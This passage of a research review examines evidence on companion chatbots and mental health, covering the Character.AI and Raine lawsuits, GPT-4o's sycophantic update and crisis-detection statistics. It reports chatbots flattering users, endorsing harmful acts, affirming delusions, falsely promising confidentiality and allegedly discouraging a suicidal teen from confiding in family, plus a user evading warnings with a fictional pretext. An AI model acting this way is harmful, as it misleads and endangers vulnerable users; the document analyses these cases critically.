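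The choice of comparison group matters just as much. A chatbot is most likely to look helpful when compared with a waiting list, because people on the list get nothing. When the control group keeps a journal or plays word games, the chatbot has to help more than simply having something to do for ten minutes a day, and in the longer trials it did not. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues gave every participant a chatbot, so any benefit or harm shared by all versions would not show up in comparisons between them.

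Some trials were also too small to detect modest effects reliably. With 78 people in the Replika group and 77 in the games group, Guingrich and Graziano's trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD, but only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the gain in positive emotion that Cachia and colleagues reported. The trial by Kirk and colleagues was much larger, so its null result on warmth is stronger evidence.

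Participants in the three main trials were asked to talk to a chatbot for between five and ten minutes a day, though in two of the trials they could talk for longer. De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom spent hours at a time with it or kept it open while they worked. Nobody has randomly assigned people to that much companionship, and it would be hard to justify doing so. The trials therefore provide the least evidence about heavy users, who are of greatest concern.

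They also chose to use a chatbot, while most participants in these experiments talked to one because researchers asked them to. A person who downloads Replika after a bereavement may have few alternatives. Guingrich and Graziano did compare 31 more vulnerable members of their Replika group, who were lonelier and had more mental health problems, with the other 47. The vulnerable participants did not report larger effects on their relationships, but the sample was too small to detect anything but a large difference.

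### Severe harm to a few users

The average effect in a trial can be zero even if the chatbot seriously harms some users. The chatbot might help some people and hurt others by about the same amount. Even if it helps nobody, a few severe cases would barely change the average of a large group.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 800 people talked to a warm model. If the model had caused a drastic decline of 2 SD in the emotional health of eight of them (1%) and had no effect on anyone else, the group's average would have fallen by 0.02 SD, well within the margin of error of 0.05 SD. About 20 people would have had to decline that far to lower the average by 0.05 SD.

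Counting severe cases directly would be more sensitive, but it also has limits. Participants had a "Report Harm" button during every conversation and used it only for technical problems. That doesn't establish that nobody came to harm, since someone in a crisis may not press a button. Even if none of the 1,996 people had, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 665. (When an event never occurs in a sample, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of people.)

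The trials were also safer than ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare and at the end gave them information about relationships with AI. Guingrich spoke to each participant at the start and end. None of the three main trials included anyone under 18.

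## Character.AI, its teenage users and the ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022 and for years let minors talk freely to its chatbots. By January 2024 it had about 3.5 million visitors a day, most of them aged 16 to 30. After a mother sued over her son's death, the company added several safeguards, and in November 2025 it stopped offering open-ended chat to minors. Less than a year later it filed for bankruptcy and offered its users' conversations for sale.

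### How the service works

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who worked on the farewell study) founded Character.AI in 2021. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, an early language model built for conversation.

Each character on the service is a language model playing a part. Anyone can create one by entering a name, a description and a definition, then share it or keep it private. Users talk to fictional people, celebrities, interviewers and supposed therapists. They can also give themselves a persona, a role that affects how characters respond to them.

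Character.AI has too many user-made characters to check each one as thoroughly as it could check a single assistant, but it controls the model that generates all their replies. The best-known lawsuit against the company alleges that custom characters' behavior depends mainly on that model and its training, and less on what their creators write.

### Sewell Setzer's case, as his mother pleaded it

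Megan Garcia brought that lawsuit in October 2024 against Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarizes her allegations. The court had to assume they were true when deciding whether the case could go ahead, and they were never tested at trial.

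According to the complaint, Setzer started using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked to characters presented as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of these conversations were romantic or sexual, and one character asked him to stay faithful to it. Garcia alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character.

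His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, on the day he died, and wrote to the character about coming home to her, which the character encouraged him to do.

The messages can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, especially since the boy already had a diagnosis and had just lost access to his phone.

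### The May 2025 ruling on speech and product liability

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, could plausibly make the defendants liable. Conway let most of the claims proceed.

The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States. They argued that a chatbot's output is speech and that users have a right to receive it. Their lawyers warned that ruling otherwise could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to a report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

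The company had compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media. Conway replied that it had not explained how they were alike. Games have First Amendment protection because they communicate ideas, and she was not convinced that a language model's output does. She drew on a content moderation opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. If a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular position, the algorithm carries out their choice, but if they ask a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", it is less clear that any person has chosen what to exclude.

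The ruling therefore left the question open. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by an American free-speech group, calls the analysis "cursory" and notes that the defendants had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. The criticism has some merit, because people write the definitions of many characters and Conway did not discuss whether this makes the output partly their expression.

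Conway went further on product liability, holding that Character.AI is a product insofar as a claim concerns defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. Under Florida law, the maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes without proof of carelessness. The defendants had argued that Character.AI was a service. Courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, which has defeated lawsuits blaming video games for violence. But a Florida court had made a similar distinction, treating Lyft's app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

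Among other defects, Garcia alleged that the app had no age checks, no way to report problems and no way for users to exclude indecent content. These are clearly part of the app's design. Her complaint that the characters had human mannerisms, such as writing "Uhm", is harder to classify because the mannerism consists of words. A trial would have had to draw the line between design and expression.

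The claims against Google also survived, because Garcia alleged that the company had supplied technology and computing power while knowing the dangers. Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She found that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was directed at Setzer rather than at his mother.

### What the settlements leave undecided

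In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and related lawsuits over harm to young users, without disclosing the financial terms. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that Garcia's case formally ended in October. No court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, whether the app was defective or whether Google shared responsibility. Future plaintiffs can cite Conway's order, but other courts don't have to follow it. A later section covers similar lawsuits against OpenAI.

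State governments have also sued the company. Kentucky sued in January 2026 and is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The state alleges that the company didn't get verifiable parental consent for children under 13 and secretly used minors' confidences to improve its model. Pennsylvania sued in May, alleging that characters presented themselves as licensed doctors.

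### Safeguards before the ban

| Date | Safeguard | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A pop-up with a suicide prevention hotline, triggered by certain phrases | Users in crisis who were talking only to a chatbot |
| December 2024 | Clearer disclaimers that characters are not real people | Users who believed a character was human or qualified |
| December 2024 | A separate model for under-18s, with filters on what users and characters write | Sexual and violent content |
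| December 2024 | A notice after 60 minutes of continuous use | Long sessions |
| March 2025 | A weekly report to parents | Parents who didn't know about their child's use |

There is little public evidence on whether any of these measures worked, so most conclusions about them have to come from how they operate.

Whether the pop-up appeared depended on the user's wording. In his last messages, as quoted in the complaint, Setzer wrote about coming home and did not mention suicide, so a filter that looks for certain phrases might have missed them. In 2026 the company announced further measures to direct users to mental health resources.

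What the characters said could undermine the disclaimers. According to a court filing by state attorneys general, quoted by Jones, two consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, and it promised that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". A user may read the disclaimer once and then read such assurances for weeks.

At first, Character.AI relied on the age users gave to decide who got the separate model for teenagers. Some users complained that characters had become too restrictive and lost their personality. This suggests that the changes were noticeable, but it doesn't show that they made teenagers safer.

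The weekly report told parents how long their child had used the service and which characters the child talked to most, but not what the child had written. It could have helped in a case like Setzer's, where the parents saw a change in their son without knowing the reason. But the teenager had to turn the report on, which teenagers with something to hide were probably less likely to do.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

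On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lowered that limit. They could still read their old conversations and use the app to create videos and images. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many ways more conservative than those of its competitors.

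The earlier filters were meant to remove harmful messages. The ban also addressed a problem that filters can't solve, because a teenager can become dependent on a character that never writes anything inappropriate.

The shrinking limit gave teenagers almost four weeks to prepare, whereas Replika's users had no warning. Research on Replika and similar services still gives reason to expect some distress, but no study has established how the ban affected Character.AI's teenage users.

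To enforce the ban, the company used its own age-estimation software and outside services, including Persona, which can check a face scan or an identity document. It is not known how many teenagers got past these checks. According to court filings from November 2026, 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million US accounts were registered to minors, but some of those accounts may be inactive, and the figure would not include teenagers who passed as adults. A teenager who passes as an adult may be worse off than before the ban, because the adult service lacks the filters made for minors. A later section covers age prediction in ChatGPT.

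There is also no reliable evidence of where the teenagers went after the ban. In the comparison cited earlier, general-purpose assistants handled teenagers' crises better than companion chatbots did, so teenagers who moved to an assistant may have become safer. Those who moved to a less cautious companion app may not have. To find out whether the ban helped, researchers would have needed to follow the same teenagers across apps, starting before November 2025.

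### A year of use among adults

The closest evidence on long-term use of Character.AI comes from adults. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users who had used the service for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey.

The researchers measured how large a part the chatbots played in people's daily lives (intensity), how much people used them for companionship, and how readily people confided in them. They also asked six questions about well-being, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. The second survey added a question about time spent with others in person.

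People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and to confide in them a year later. This fits Shi and colleagues' argument that emotional attachment can grow out of use that began for other reasons. Confiding at the start did not predict more intensive use later.

Sustained use was associated with lower well-being. The table gives standardized coefficients, which show the difference in one measure, in standard deviations (SD), when another is one SD higher.

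| Chatbot use at the second survey | Link with well-being | Link with time spent in person | Link with well-being through time in person | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Confiding | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

These links are small. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense scored 0.08 standard deviations lower on well-being, roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Well-being a year earlier was a far better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.75.

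In Zhang and colleagues' figures, less time with other people accounts for less than a third of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, though they conclude that it is the main explanation. They calculate this part by multiplying the link between intensity of chatbot use and in-person time (−0.17) by the link between in-person time and well-being (0.14), which gives about −0.02. The remaining −0.06 is no longer statistically significant, but that does not mean it is zero.

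The study can't show that chatbots lowered anyone's well-being, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time. People who already felt low may have seen less of their friends and turned to chatbots. Use at the start of the study gives the best test of which came first, and on its own it did not significantly predict well-being a year later (−0.03 for intensity). The researchers also simulated levels of use between the two surveys, and the link to well-being became weaker the closer the simulated level was to the first survey.

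Another problem is that 63% of participants dropped out, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who had been happier or had used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured but couldn't correct for others. The dropout also makes simple comparisons misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but part of this gap may be due to who dropped out.

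Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Leaving them out strengthened several of the links, and the one for intensity went from −0.08 to −0.12.

In the first survey, the average answer about daily use fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes", so many of these adults would seldom have seen the 60-minute notice. The study included no teenagers, who may use the service differently.

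### Bankruptcy and the objection to selling chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs, potential liability from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. It planned to sell its assets, including what its users had written, to pay its debts.

The company argued that its privacy policy allowed it to transfer user data, according to the news digest *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). State attorneys general asked for nine conditions to protect users, but *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the draft sale contract contained none of them. On 18 November the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed a privacy ombudsman to advise the court.

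By then Character.AI had chosen an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's debts. The bidder had been registered only one day before it was chosen, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved the opening bid on condition that Character.AI name the backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

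In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's plan to auction users' private chats. The sale also included internet addresses, location-related data and the risk scores Character.AI had given users it flagged, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) adds that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. Character.AI had told users that it would not sell their personal information. The states also objected to a separate deal with Disney, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*.

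Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company puts the bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. Both deals need court approval, and the judge has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

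The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18, and their data, will not transfer.

### What confided data is worth

Garcia had already argued that Character.AI unjustly enriched itself with her son's personal data, which she said it used to hold his attention and train its models. The defendants replied that he had received the service in return. Conway let the claim proceed because she was not prepared to say that access to an app was adequate compensation for his data.

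The winning bid works out at about $1.50 per US account, but it also pays for the brand, the apps and the models, so the auction doesn't give a price for the chats alone. The chats are valuable to whoever runs the service because users find it harder to leave a character that remembers their lives. A buyer could also use them for training or, unless the court forbids it, for purposes the users never expected.

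Blocking the transfer would also harm attached users, who would lose their companions and the history they share with them, much as Replika's users felt they had. Asking each user whether to move, export or delete their chats would let those who want continuity keep it without exposing everyone else.

Excluding minors' accounts does not protect everyone who used the service as a minor. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult, the account counts as an adult's. Someone who confided in a character at 15 and is now 18 may also fall outside the exclusion, because the company's statement refers to "under-18 users". The attorneys general had asked for broader protection, arguing that state law bars the sale of any chats users wrote as minors.

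Leaving out the chats also doesn't remove what the models learned from them. Character.AI acknowledges that it trains its models on users' conversations, and Jones notes that personal information can sometimes be recovered from a trained model. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built with data from children under 13. The attorneys general asked the Delaware court to keep models trained on sensitive chats out of the sale, but the company's announcement lists its AI models among the assets going to Smirks and Pangs.

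## ChatGPT, excessive agreement and users in crisis

ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, but the lawsuits against its developer, OpenAI, make many of the same allegations as those against Character.AI. The best-known lawsuit concerns GPT-4o, the model whose retirement users later protested. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

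OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday the company could see the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

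OpenAI's early explanation focused on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score well. The signals include accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

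An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 10% of the total score, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64. With the individual scores unchanged, the flattering reply wins once users' ratings make up more than about 29% of the total.

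OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. That test was unlikely to catch the problem, because a model trained to win users' approval should do well on a test of that approval.

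Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour went against OpenAI's specification for its models, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when its metrics are good.

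### What agreement does to people

Sycophancy predates the April update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models' answers with people's and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. This figure seems to mean percentage points, because on general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher.

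The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. A third set contained statements about harmful acts, including deception, forgery and self-harm, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the models had to give a bare verdict of guilty or not guilty on the Reddit posts. Random guessing would have sided with the poster half the time, so the 51% may reflect poor judgment as much as flattery. For the other two sets, the percentages cover only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which made up less than a third of a typical model's replies.

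The evidence on how agreement affects people is stronger, because it comes from three randomized experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

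| Experiment | Also varied | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | Warm or machine-like style | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict (801 people) | Reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Participant's own conflict (800 people) | Nothing | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between the agreeing and disagreeing replies, in points on a seven-point scale. Willingness to repair covered apologizing, doing something to improve matters and changing one's own behaviour. The effect was smaller for people's own conflicts, where agreement reduced willingness to repair by about 10%, but this result is probably the better guide to real use. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received disagreeing replies apologized or admitted fault, compared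 with 50% of those who had received agreeing ones.

Neither a warm style nor the label significantly changed these judgments. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. Participants often called the agreeable model "objective" or "fair".

In the live conversations, people also rated the agreeable model's answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy. The April update fits that argument, since users' approval helped to produce its sycophancy and persuaded OpenAI to release it. The claim in the paper's title that sycophancy "promotes dependence" goes further than this evidence, which covers only people's willingness to use the model again.

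The study also had no group that talked to a neutral model, so the gap could arise because agreement made people more certain, because criticism made them doubt themselves, or both. The researchers left out a neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. No one knows who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so a person who became less willing to apologize may not have owed an apology.

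### Delusions that a chatbot affirms

A chatbot's excessive agreement may do little harm to someone who has quarrelled with a friend, but it is more dangerous for someone who has begun to believe that strangers are following them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says enthusiastically that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this as play, respond with curiosity and so reinforce the belief.

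The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in November 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. By August 2025 he had received many emails from users, relatives and journalists describing such cases. He thought his hypothesis was probably right but called for systematic research, because most of the reports were anecdotes.

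Journalists have described people who came to believe that ChatGPT was conscious, spoke for spirits or was exposing a conspiracy. Futurism reviewed transcripts in which ChatGPT told a man that the FBI was targeting him. There are fewer clinical reports. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, said in 2025 that he had treated 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms tied to long chatbot use. Most were young adults with underlying vulnerabilities. Doctors at the same university described a woman with no history of psychosis who believed she could talk to her dead brother through a chatbot.

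The press calls this "AI psychosis", but it is not a recognized diagnosis. Several psychiatrists object that the reports mostly concern delusions, whereas psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. The name also suggests that AI is the cause, which is disputed, and it can group very different cases together. For example, a 60-year-old man developed paranoia and hallucinations after he consulted ChatGPT about his diet and replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide poisoning explains his symptoms without a chatbot having affirmed a delusion.

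A chatbot could cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. The woman who believed she was talking to her brother may be such a case, but her lack of earlier episodes is weak evidence, since everyone who becomes psychotic has a first episode. More than 60% of members of the Human Line Project, a support group, reported no history of mental illness, which is weak evidence for the same reason. People also join that group because they already believe that a chatbot harmed them.

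A chatbot could instead trigger or worsen an illness in someone already at risk. Sakata's patients fit this explanation best, as does a lawsuit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. The plaintiff, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it made them worse.

Heavy chatbot use could also be a symptom of mental illness. During a manic episode, people often sleep little, talk a lot and pursue grand ideas, and a chatbot will respond agreeably at any hour. A relative who later reads the transcripts might blame the chatbot for an episode that had already started.

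These explanations can all be true of one person, if an illness leads to long conversations and the chatbot's agreement then makes the illness worse. Dated transcripts could help to separate the explanations by showing whether the user or the chatbot first raised the false belief. Doctors could also compare the dates with when the person stopped sleeping or withdrew from others. Researchers would need transcripts from many patients, though, including some whose delusions the chatbot challenged.

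### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. The case is pending, and the following account of Adam's conversations with ChatGPT is their allegation, though the complaint quotes from his chat logs.

Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began telling it about suicidal thoughts in November. At first it encouraged him to think positively. The Raines allege that from January it gave him information about suicide methods. It repeatedly advised him to seek help, but several times it also discouraged him from confiding in his family and suggested that it understood him better than they did.

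His parents argue that these were foreseeable results of OpenAI's decisions. They allege that the company dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide, told the model to assume that users meant well, and shortened safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software also flagged Adam's messages many times, but nobody acted on the flags.

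OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility in a filing in November 2025. It made several arguments:

- Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.
- ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, for example that he was creating a character.
- He had found similar information elsewhere, including on another AI service.
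- He had told ChatGPT that he had sought help from people close to him and that they had ignored him.
- His use of ChatGPT broke its terms of service.

The earlier suicidal thoughts are more relevant to whether ChatGPT caused the death than to whether its safeguards were adequate, because crisis safeguards exist for people who have such thoughts. The 100 referrals help OpenAI by showing that ChatGPT often did what it was supposed to do, but they also suggest that it detected the danger many times and continued the conversation.

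*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. The total alone is weak evidence of harm, because warnings and hotline referrals also mention suicide. A court would have to examine the messages' content and how it changed over the months.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

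On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. The company did not explain the cause, but several are possible given how language models work.

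Training makes safe replies more likely, but it doesn't give a model safety rules to look up before each reply. What the model writes also depends on the conversation so far. After hundreds of messages in which it has acted as an intimate friend, the most plausible continuation is another message in that role. Training examples may also be mostly short, which would leave the model with little training in refusing someone it has been talking to for weeks.

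A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at a time. In a very long conversation, the software may cut or condense the oldest messages, possibly including the one in which the user disclosed a plan. A later question may then look innocent. Starting a new chat can have the same effect if the model can't see the earlier one.

OpenAI also runs classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous content and block it. The company said that these classifiers sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were, and that it was adjusting the thresholds for blocking.

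### The state suits and the question of liability

Other families sued OpenAI after the Raines did. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that a court had combined several such cases in a single California proceeding. It asked people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances. The proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The father in that family alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to the death of his 15-year-old son.

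State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026. Florida filed in June, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, and they describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of making users dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

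California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging deceptive safety claims and a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Campbell reported the next day that Oregon had also sued the company, over child safety (*Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026).

The eight October suits rely on consumer protection laws, according to *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026). Under such laws, a state can generally win by showing that a company misled consumers, without proving that the product caused a particular death. Neither a win nor a loss for the states would therefore settle the question in Raine.

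No court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death. Character.AI and Google settled the Setzer case before trial. The families in the California proceeding do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's own estimates of how many ChatGPT users are in crisis, which lawsuits can't show. The table applies these estimates to 800 million weekly users, a figure that Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) attributes to Altman.

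| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

(The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

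Some users show more than one sign, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people a week. The yearly total would be higher, because different people go through a crisis in different weeks. If the shares had stayed the same, the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI now reports would include 840,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning.

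Being counted in these estimates is not a diagnosis. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because they include no comparison with people who don't use it. They do show how often its safeguards are needed. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be 12,000 people.

### Why detection produces false alarms

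OpenAI warns that its estimates could change considerably, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when what is being measured is rare. This rarity also means that even a good detector produces many false alarms.

Suppose a detector recognizes 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, at a true rate of 0.07%:

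- 700 users show the signs, and the detector flags 630 of them.
- The other 999,300 users do not, but the detector flags 1% of them, or 9,993.
- Of the 10,623 people flagged, only about 6% show the signs.

Estimating the rate by counting flags would give 1.06% instead of 0.07%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.06% of healthy users, or one in 1,600. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more people in danger. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds.

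How precise a detector needs to be depends on what happens after it flags someone. Showing a hotline number to 16 people when only one needs it does little harm, although users may learn to ignore frequent warnings. Mistakenly telling a relative that someone may be suicidal can embarrass or endanger that person. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

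### What OpenAI changed

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI retrain ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5. They wrote ideal replies and rated the model's replies. OpenAI released the new version on 3 October 2025. The new version is meant to detect signs of distress, avoid affirming delusions, suggest professional help and, when users prefer talking to it, encourage them to spend time with people.

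OpenAI also began moving sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, as it had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It made crisis hotlines available in more places and added reminders to take breaks. A later section covers these reminders and the protections for teenagers. In February 2026, OpenAI said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, who would be notified when the user might need support. A trusted contact can do things that a chatbot can't, such as visit the user, but false alarms matter most for this measure.

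### How OpenAI measured the improvement

OpenAI says its October update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, based on estimates from real conversations. The company also published results from two other kinds of test.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer unsatisfactory replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
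| Fewer unsatisfactory replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Satisfactory replies in automated tests, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians found much smaller improvements, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% reduction would make the total about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians saw 39%. They judged difficult conversations rather than typical ones, which may explain the gap, or OpenAI's own measures may be more generous.

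The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. If half of all replies were good, two people answering at random would agree on 50%. Experts therefore often differ about what a good reply is, which limits how exactly a model can meet their standard.

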